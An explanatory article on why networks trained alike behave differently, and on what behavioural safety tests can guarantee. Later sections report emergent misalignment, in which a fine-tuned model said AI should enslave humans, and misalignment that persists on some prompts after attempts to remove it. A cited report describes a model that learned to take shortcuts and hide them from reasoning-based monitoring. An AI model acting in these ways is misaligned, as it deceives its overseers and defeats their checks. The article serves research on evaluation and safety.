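For language, D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. To measure gender associations, they compared the rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the rating when "a man" replaced "a woman". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences in rating with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 networks, although all of them did about equally well on the task. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0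 and 96.5 percent while the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, among models of different types.

Both the original training seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered. Before any fine-tuning, the five copies' scores on a benchmark of social stereotypes spanned 3.35 points. This was more than the gap between the top six models on the benchmark's public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

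### Chance differences and shared defects

Poor results on new data can also come from a mismatch between the training data and the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they considered cancerous, perhaps using information that isn't in the photographs. A network that ignored the ink would therefore score worse on test images from the same source. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, and we expect every retrained copy to share it.

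With underspecification, nothing in the training procedure favors a network without the defect, even though such a network can score just as well on the ordinary test. Fixing the defect therefore need not lower that score, whereas fixing a structural failure might.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 BERT classifiers and found wide variation among them, as well as a defect they all shared. Juneja and colleagues later sorted the same classifiers into two clusters, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts.

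McCoy and colleagues tested the networks on HANS, which includes misleading sentence pairs like those described earlier. In the pairs below, the second sentence never follows from the first, and guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent across the 100 networks.

| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
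| Extra phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive sentence turned into an active one | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Performance on sentences with swapped subjects and objects depended heavily on the seed. All 100 networks failed on passives, which looks more like a structural failure. But this doesn't prove that a network must fail on passives to score well on MNLI. All the networks started from the same pre-trained weights, and a different starting point or training method might produce one that handles passives correctly.

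McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating BERT's pretraining would increase the variation in accuracy on HANS. D'Amour and colleagues repeated it and found that accuracy depended on the pretraining seed as well. They also ran other stress tests on the same task and found that results on most of them were only weakly correlated with one another, so a network that does well on one may do badly on another.

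### Same score, different answers

Like the compressed models described earlier, retrained networks with the same score can give different answers on the ordinary test. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. One measure of it is the share of cases on which two such models disagree.

On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' networks disagreed on 6.9 percent of the ordinary MNLI sentence pairs. All 100 networks were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526. On the other 28 percent, whether a network was right depended on the seed. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary photographs and 51 percent of ObjectNet images. Two BiT networks disagreed on 6 and 25 percent, respectively.

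If retrained networks are calibrated as a group, two of them disagree, on average, on as many questions as one of them gets wrong. Suppose a share q of the networks answer "yes" to a question. Two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that among all questions with the same q, the right answer is "yes" for a share q. A network picked at random therefore answers "yes" when the truth is "no", or the reverse, with the same probability, 2q(1 − q).

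For the networks above, disagreement is lower than the rule predicts. ResNet-50 gets 24 percent of ordinary photographs wrong, but two copies disagree on only 16 percent. The MNLI networks get 16 percent of their examples wrong but disagree on only 7 percent. Retrained networks evidently share many of their mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels, since McCoy and colleagues found questionable labels among the sentence pairs that every network got wrong.

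*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) explains why networks that differ on so many individual cases still have similar average scores. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Average accuracy was 94.4 percent, and some runs exceeded 95 percent. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the top quarter of networks on the first half did only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second.

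The errors on different images were almost independent. For instance, 36.2 percent of the networks got one image right and 60.7 percent got another right. If the two results were independent, 22.0 percent would get both right, and 21.8 percent did. Such errors largely cancel in an average over 10,000 images.

Jordan used this to separate luck from real differences in accuracy. If errors were independent, the test scores would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess implies that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

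Differences between the networks cancelled out less on unfamiliar images. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimates that true accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The extra variation means that errors on sketches tend to occur together, so some networks really are better at sketches than others, though Jordan leaves the reason open.

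These differences are tiny compared with the range of 0 to 66 percent on swapped subjects and objects. A collection of sketches tests many visual skills at once, and a network's strengths and weaknesses can offset each other in the average. Each HANS category tests a single grammatical distinction, so a network that misses it can answer nearly every question in that category wrong.

Even ordinary test scores can vary a lot between runs if training is unstable. When Jordan fine-tuned the large version of BERT 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 2.08 points, about ten times that of the smaller version.

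### Networks trained to differ

Changing the random seed produces only the kinds of networks that a training method tends to return. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) instead trains several networks together and penalizes them for being alike.

One data set consists of collages with four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each tile shows one of two classes, and in the training data all four tiles always match the label, so a network could rely on any of them. In each of four test sets, only one tile still matches the label, so a network's scores on these sets show which tiles it uses.

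The penalty is based on each network's input gradient, which lists how much the output changes per small change in each pixel. For two networks with gradients u and v, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them:

(u·v)² / (‖u‖²‖v‖²)

The first penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. On its own, it mostly produced networks that each relied on a few isolated pixels, so a second penalty keeps the gradients close to directions in which real images vary. After training, the researchers fine-tuned each network on the parts of the image it relied on most.

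The table gives percent accuracy on the four test sets. The last column is for a network trained on the same kind of images as the test set.

| Tile that matches the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight varied networks | Trained on the test's kind of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| House number | 50.0 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Clothing | About 50 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Vehicle | 50.0 | 67.4 | 68.6 |

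Ordinary training produced a network that used only a few pixels of the digit, which was the easiest tile to learn. If networks trained from different random seeds all rely on the digit, comparing them will show no variation, and one could wrongly conclude that the data require a network to use it.

Teney and colleagues found a similar pattern in recognizing tumors in microscope images of tissue from new hospitals. They kept most of a trained network fixed and retrained only its final classifier. With different random seeds, accuracy on the test hospital stayed at 68.4 percent, give or take 0.1. When they trained 12 varied classifiers at once, the best reached 81.6 percent, while others did worse than the ordinarily trained classifier.

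To get these gains, a developer has to pick the right network, and scores on familiar data can't identify it. In the collages, four networks that each use a different tile can all score perfectly on images like the training data. A larger test set of the same kind would not separate them, because all four tiles would still indicate the same label in every image. Any rule that uses such scores to pick one of the four will pick the wrong network for some use in which another tile matters.

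Developers can use additional assumptions or data to choose among networks with the same test score. They may know that the label refers to the vehicle, or have some labeled examples from the new setting. For the tissue images, accuracy on fewer than 1,000 labeled images from the test hospital almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the rest. But the best network for that hospital was typically not the best for another new hospital, so a single out-of-distribution test may favor the wrong network for a different setting.

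Other researchers have reported that models with higher accuracy on familiar data often have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too. Teney and colleagues accept that choosing models by their scores on familiar data may be a useful rule of thumb, but say that its limits are poorly understood. The correlation may hold across models of very different quality but not help in choosing among networks with equal scores.

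### Language models with equal loss

The usual score for a language model is its average loss on held-out text, which measures how well the model predicts each next token. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) argues that models can have equal or nearly equal loss and still differ in abilities that matter to users.

The main example from Reizinger and colleagues is an artificial language with two rules: each text has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The text "aabb" follows both. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, but a model can still follow the first by adding "bb". They call this behavior "rule extrapolation".

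The loss averages over texts in the language, and none of them begins with "abaa", so this prompt is out-of-distribution. A model can continue it in any way without changing its loss, even if the test set is infinite.

The researchers trained small transformers on this language in three ways. Some models got only ordinary training, some also got extra examples of rule-breaking prompts with the right number of b's, and others got extra examples of such prompts with the wrong number.

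| Training | Held-out loss | First rule followed after rule-breaking prompts | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7 percent | 34 to 63 percent |
| Extra correct examples | 0.0199 | 83 percent | 63 to 100 percent |
| Extra wrong examples | 0.0223 | 0 percent | 0 percent |

The losses are close but not identical, and the model with the best extrapolation also has the lowest loss. That small difference hardly weakens the argument, because the prompts in question don't count toward the loss. The contrast between 0 and 83 percent shows how large a difference extra training can make at about the same loss. Under ordinary training, the range in the first row shows how much the seed matters.

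Real text is more varied, so few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues extend the argument to rare prompts using in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. They start with a model that provably has this ability on text from a simple random process. They construct a second model that matches the first except after long prompts made up of examples, where it gives the second-best answer a slightly higher probability than the best one. As the number of examples grows, such prompts become exponentially rarer, and the difference between the two models' average losses shrinks toward zero.

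Suppose that one text in a million contains such a prompt, and that the correct probabilities of two possible answers are 0.6 and 0.4. A model that swaps them has an extra loss of 0.2 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.08, on each of these texts. Averaged over all texts, the extra loss is about 0.00000008, which is too small to detect in any realistic measurement of average loss. But a tester who recorded the probabilities after a single such prompt would detect the swap. The proof shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

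Their third case concerns models that compute exactly the same function but respond differently to fine-tuning. In the earlier network, whose output is w₁w₂x for positive inputs, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the output x, so they agree on every test input. But a small step of gradient descent changes the output in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and about 100 for the second, so the same training step moves the second network's output about 50 times as far. Redundant directions therefore have no effect on the behavior of a finished network, but they can matter if someone trains it further.

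### Different internal states at the same loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested how well models with almost the same loss can be adapted to new tasks. They generated artificial text from a random grammar, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach (3.196). They trained transformers with 235 million weights to fill in missing tokens, then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal states to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

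One model had ordinary training, while another had an added objective designed to make it bad at the later tasks without raising its loss. The third row of the table is for an imaginary model whose internal states are the correct token probabilities.

| Model | Loss | Task A, percent correct | Task B, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Trained to adapt badly | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
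| Correct probabilities only | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The imaginary model has a perfect loss but the worst results on both tasks. Models trained without deliberate sabotage also differed. Accuracy on the later tasks kept rising when ordinary training continued after the loss had leveled off. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9 points on the grammar text and 2.0 points on more realistic text written by another language model.

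These results concern what a classifier can extract from a model's internal states, not how the model itself answers prompts. Liu and colleagues also note that models trained on real large-scale text don't yet come this close to the lowest possible loss. Small differences in loss between such models may still reflect real differences in ability.

### Repeated training of language models

The most direct test is to train a language model several times with different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia family of open language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compares the runs' performance on downstream tasks, their internal states and how their weights change during training. It concludes that language modeling "remains largely stable" across seeds, with some exceptions.

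This is more reassuring for testers than the BERT results, but the two don't necessarily conflict. D'Amour and colleagues' BERT copies also had stable scores on the tasks they had trained for, and they differed on tests of particular shortcuts and stereotypes. Networks with stable average scores can also disagree on individual questions, as Jordan's image classifiers did.

Ten seeds are enough to reveal common differences but can easily miss rare ones. If one training run in 20 produced a model with some dangerous behavior, there would be a 60 percent chance that none of the ten models of a given size had it.

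## How far does training narrow the possibilities?

Separately trained copies of a language model usually behave much alike, even though an evaluation leaves most of a large network's weight directions undetermined. This similarity is the basis for the strongest argument that weight counts exaggerate the problem, which is that training reaches only a small share of the networks the weights allow, and most of those that do well on familiar data also do well on new data of the same kind.

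Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained a neural network with 269,722 weights and a linear model with 298,369 weights on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Both labeled every training image correctly, but on new images the network scored 92 percent and the linear model 49 percent. The number of weights can't explain this difference, so something else must lead the network to weights that work on new images.

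### Simple functions fill more of weight space

One explanation is that some functions take up far more of weight space than others. A simpler function leaves more weights free, as in the seven-weight network described earlier, so random weights should produce it more often.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes/no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew random weights up to 10 billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The function in place r on the resulting list had a probability of roughly:

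P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r)

The most common function therefore has a probability of about 1 percent. If the formula holds for the whole list of functions, which is far too long to sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their lists of outputs.

This preference is strong, but it doesn't single out one function. By the same formula, the million most common functions account for only about 16 percent of random networks, and half of all random networks compute a function that ranks below about 10¹⁹th in frequency. The preference also helps only when the right answer is simple. The small network did poorly on new inputs when the researchers trained it on complex functions. In the collages described earlier, a preference for simplicity leads a network to recognize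 the digit, even if the developer wanted it to recognize the vehicle.

Developers find weights by training, not by random sampling, so we also need to know whether training favors the same functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared random sampling with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each training step from a small batch of examples. For each set-up, the researchers trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each one labeled every training example correctly. They counted two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set. Random weights almost never fit the training data, so the researchers estimated the sampling probabilities with Gaussian processes, a mathematical description of infinitely wide random networks.

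The two sets of probabilities agreed closely on small image collections and movie reviews, even though the sampling probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the network's design accounts for most of the preference, while the training method and batch size have smaller effects. The comparison can't detect differences on inputs outside the test set.

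### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent is biased toward some of the solutions that fit the training data. When it trains the polynomial from zero weights, it finds the smallest weights that fit, regardless of how much space other solutions fill. Researchers disagree about how much such biases matter in neural networks.

A direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits all the training data, a procedure called Guess and Check. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses it to separate the effects of the training method and the network's design. In Guess and Check experiments with two classes and at most 32 training examples, the guessed networks did worse on new data than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Yang and colleagues used larger data sets and a sampling method from physics. In many of their models, most weight settings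 with low training loss did about as well on new data as those found by SGD, or better.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Guessing would have taken far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time and tracks the training and test accuracy. Each time it visits a combination of the two accuracies, it adds a penalty that makes another visit less likely. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how many weight settings produce each one.

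SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This would reconcile the two earlier results, although 600 images is still very few. The network's shape also matters. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that, for a simplified type of network, Guess and Check does better on new data as the network gets deeper, but not as it gets wider.

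In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think training probably doesn't pick weights strictly in proportion to volume. They find it more plausible that volume determines which low-loss region training reaches, but not where in the region it stops. They also suggest that methods such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, partly undo the preference for simple functions. If they are right, a developer could weaken that preference just by changing the training method.

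### Perfect training scores, poor test scores

Some weights fit the training data but fail on new data. Huang, Emam and colleagues found such weights by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. They trained two networks to recognize house numbers, one with the added term and one without, using the same design and starting weights. Both reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images, but on new images the ordinary network scored 97.1 percent and the other scored 28.2 percent. In a smaller experiment with points on a spiral, they started this altered training from many stages of an ordinary training run and found weights that failed on new data close to the weights at every stage.

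To explain why ordinary training avoids these solutions, they estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each network by measuring how far the weights could move in each of 3,000 random directions before the loss reached 0.1. The regions around good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around these solutions. In 270,000 dimensions, a radius only 9 percent larger produces a ratio of that size.

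The exact figure is doubtful. Scherlis and Belrose show that this kind of estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small, because sampling random directions almost always misses the few in which the region extends furthest. Their improved method still finds smaller regions around networks that do badly on new data.

Training can reach a bad solution without sabotage. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks on images with random labels, then switched to the correct labels. The table gives one network's percent accuracy on new CIFAR-10 photographs. Training accuracy was at least 99.99 percent in every case.

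| Training on the correct labels | Random starting weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With shifted and mirrored copies of the images | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

(Momentum carries part of each training step over into the next.)

After training on random labels, plain SGD moved the weights only about a fifth as far as it did from a random start. It changed the bad network just enough to fit the correct labels. The three additions, all common in practice, moved the weights much further and removed the damage.

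Ordinary training therefore avoids bad solutions partly because of its starting point and details of the method that developers could change. The starting point matters for language models because fine-tuning always begins with weights that earlier training produced.

### How well one score predicts another

If training narrows the possibilities, a model's score on one test should help predict its score on others. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this relationship in many image classifiers. Models that were more accurate on images similar to their training data were also more accurate on several kinds of images that differed from it, including satellite and wildlife photographs. The pattern held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training.

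It was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue samples from new hospitals. In the studies described earlier, networks with nearly equal ordinary scores also differed on these kinds of data.

Language models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

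Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Still, these models make similar mistakes even though their weights would allow very different ones. Results from earlier models therefore help a tester predict how a new one will behave, but comparing models won't reveal an error they all share. Kim and colleagues also found that a language model used as a grader gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

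### Emergent misalignment

Training can also link behaviors in unwanted ways. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a chosen set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

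The Jacobian helps explain how training on one input can change the output on another. A gradient step that raises one output moves the weights along that output's gradient, so to first order it changes a second output in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. In the polynomial, the gradient at x = 1 is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the gradient at x is (1, 1, x, x²), so their inner product is 2 + x + x². This is positive for every x, so a step that raises f(1) raises the output everywhere. Some changes to the weights would raise f(1) and leave f(0) and f(2) the same, but gradient descent on f(1) alone doesn't make those changes.

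Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for such a link in two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of the models' harmful answers to other questions. When one insecure and one secure example were paired at random, the insecure one was the closer match 86.5 percent of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4 percent of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50 percent by chance. Both models were already misaligned, so these figures don't establish that the link was as strong when fine-tuning began.

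A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied why training tends to produce a broader change in behavior instead. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, they argue that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one, has a lower loss, and has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

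In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying the step-size schedule to try to reach a narrower solution. No schedule gave clearly better behavior on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. This is evidence that the preference for the broader solution is robust to one kind of change in training, but the researchers note that all their runs may have ended up in the same low-loss region.

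### How far the misalignment spreads

The effect is stronger on some prompts than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal states to measure how far each of 822 prompts was from the fine-tuning data. They sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and averaged the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers in each group. Harmfulness fell as distance increased, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. A developer could therefore partly predict before fine-tuning which prompts it will affect, though correlations are usually weaker for single prompts than for group averages.

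The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5 percent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to form. A few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers made the lengths equal, they could make the models misaligned again.

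Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how much a short questionnaire reveals about such changes. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets each and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. For each behavior, they calculated the shift:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60 to 80 percent, for example, is a shift of 0.5. They compared these shifts with the misalignment rate on eight questions from Betley and colleagues' original study.

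The misalignment rate on the eight questions predicted the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 104 fine-tuned models, but it was much worse at predicting which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 in the shift of at least one behavior. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero, but their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. Part of the mismatch may arise because the rates describe models after fine-tuning, while the shifts measure change from before it. Language models graded all the answers.

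Attempts to remove the misalignment can make it harder to find. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmless data into the fine-tuning data or fine-tuned the models on harmless examples afterwards. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original fine-tuning data.

### Predicting a new model from earlier ones

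Together, these results support the conclusion that a new model trained in a familiar way, with familiar scores, will probably behave on related inputs much as earlier models with those scores did. The strength of this expectation depends on the behavior. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the eight questions explained about 60 percent of the variation in the shifts, which reduces the typical prediction error by about a third. For deception, they explained 28 percent, which reduces it by only about 15 percent.

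A new design or training method makes earlier models a less reliable guide. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned all eight models with the same technique, which trains a small set of added weights. The average shift was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They suggest that Qwen's unusual design kept the technique from reaching an important part of most layers. Someone who had seen only the other seven models would have expected a much larger effect. The small effect was welcome in this case, but Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas got an unexpectedly bad result by changing only what came before ordinary training. If no benchmark measures a behavior, nobody knows how well the usual scores predict it.

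## What can a behavioral test guarantee about safety?

Results from earlier models only suggest what a new model will do. A test of the new model itself can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many weights the model has.

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses after release, and testers try it on n inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as those uses, called the deployment distribution. The chance that the model passes every trial is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5 percent if p is 3/n or more. So if the testers see no failures, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

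| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003 percent | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001 percent | 1 |

A model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail 3,000 times in ten million uses. The trials bound how often the model fails, but not how badly or on which inputs.

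The 3/n bound applies to a model that was complete before anyone drew the test inputs. If that model failed often, it would be unlikely to pass. This is consistent with the earlier sections. A model with 70 billion weights has countless neighbors that would produce the same test records and behave differently elsewhere, but we pick those neighbors to match a test set that already exists, so the bound does not apply to them.

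The trials must also be independent, and the grader must detect every failure. If the testers write 100 versions of each of 100 questions, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the bound is 3/100, not 3/10,000. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Language models used as graders may well miss some failures, since Kim and colleagues found that they tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves.

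### Forecasting rarer failures

Testers can learn more from each input by running it many times. A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply on one try in a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

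Let q be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that for large n, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln q by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or two-thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 4.1, so we would expect one query in 100,000 to have an elicitation probability above 1.7 percent.

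The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three general patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, and fit it to the ten highest values in the test.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using models from the AI company Anthropic. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In forecasts of the most effective query, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

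The forecasts have no guarantee like the 3/n bound. They depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and the test may be too small to reveal the pattern of the most extreme values. If a model fails only on inputs with some feature that no test query has, the ten highest values may contain no sign of that failure. In most of the experiments, the researchers also measured the probability of one particular harmful text or keyword, which only approximates the probability that the model gives any useful harmful answer.

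### When use differs from the test

Both methods assume that the test inputs and the real uses come from the same source. If they don't, we can sort the inputs into kinds and compare how common each kind is in use and in the test. Let w be the largest ratio between the two shares. The failure rate in use is then at most w times the failure rate in the test source, which gives:

failure rate in use ≤ w × 3/n

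For example, if medical questions make up 1 percent of the test source but 10 percent of uses, and no other kind of question has a higher ratio of use share to test share, w is 10. After 10,000 clean trials, the model could still fail 30,000 times in ten million uses. The formula holds only if the medical questions in the test are like the ones people ask in practice.

A test cannot bound the failure rate on a kind of input that its source never produces, since the model could fail on every such input and still pass. The 100 BERT classifiers described earlier, for example, did well on ordinary sentence pairs but nearly always failed on passives. If untested kinds of input make up one use in 1,000, they could add 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

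A test may also miss a problem because the inputs that trigger it are much rarer in the test source than in use. Suppose one kind of input makes up one in 100,000 inputs in the test source but one in 100 in use. A sample of 10,000 test inputs has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. A model that always failed on these inputs would usually pass the test, yet fail 100,000 times in ten million uses. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves lower bounds on the error of any risk estimate in such cases, and similar bounds apply even if the testers choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

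Nobody knows w exactly for a language model. Long prompts rarely repeat word for word, so testers have to compare broad kinds of text, and the model may behave differently on two prompts of the same kind. Data from a limited trial release can help, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can't account for later changes in what people ask.

### When the test helps choose the model

The 3/n bound also fails if a developer uses the test inputs to choose the model. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, each with a true failure rate of 0.3 percent, and tests them all on the same 1,000 inputs. Each has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 1,000. If the candidates fail independently, the chance that at least one of them passes is 99.4 percent. The developer could then release a model that has a perfect score but is no safer than the others.

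For a fixed list of k candidates, we can correct the bound by adding the natural logarithm of k:

failure rate of the chosen model ≤ (3 + ln k)/n

With 100 candidates, this gives 7.6/n, which is only about two and a half times the original bound.

Training on the test inputs amounts to choosing a model from a far longer list. By the earlier estimate from memorization experiments, a model with 70 billion weights can compute at least 2^252,000,000,000 different functions. The natural logarithm of this number is about 175 billion, so the formula gives no useful bound unless the test has more than 175 billion items. A large number of weights can therefore make a reused test worthless as a guarantee, although it doesn't affect what a fresh test can guarantee.

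The formula covers the worst of these functions. Ordinary training usually produces a much better one, while a deliberate null-space edit produces one closer to the worst case.

Training can also spoil a measurement without using any particular test question. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an example, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the pressure against taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training:

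- words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning
- signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

A tester who looked only for mentions of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement, even though the solutions showed more signs of shortcuts. This tester would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start of training and more than one in three at the end.

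### When the weights change after the test

A test result applies only to the weights the testers used. Developers often change a model afterwards, such as by fine-tuning or compressing it. If the new model behaves differently from the old one on a share d of uses, its failure rate after n clean trials of the old model could be as high as 3/n + d. With 10,000 clean trials, a change that affects 1 percent of uses raises the number of possible failures in ten million uses from 3,000 to 103,000.

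Most changes in behavior are not failures, so this is a worst case. But the compressed models described earlier show that a small change in the average score doesn't prove that d is small. Testers can estimate d by running both models on new inputs and comparing the answers, without deciding which are right. If they find no differences in 10,000 independent comparisons, d is below about 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence.

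Safety test results also depend on the software around the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, one of which has additional safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic states which product it used in each test. It also reports that the model did better in both single questions and longer conversations about harmful topics when it received the safety instructions used on the company's website. Someone who runs the same weights without those instructions can't rely on the better result.

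Anthropic ran most of these tests on the final version of the model. Outside testers also examined other versions, including ones without harmlessness training. Versions without this training can reveal abilities that safety training might hide, but their rates of harmful answers don't apply to the released model.

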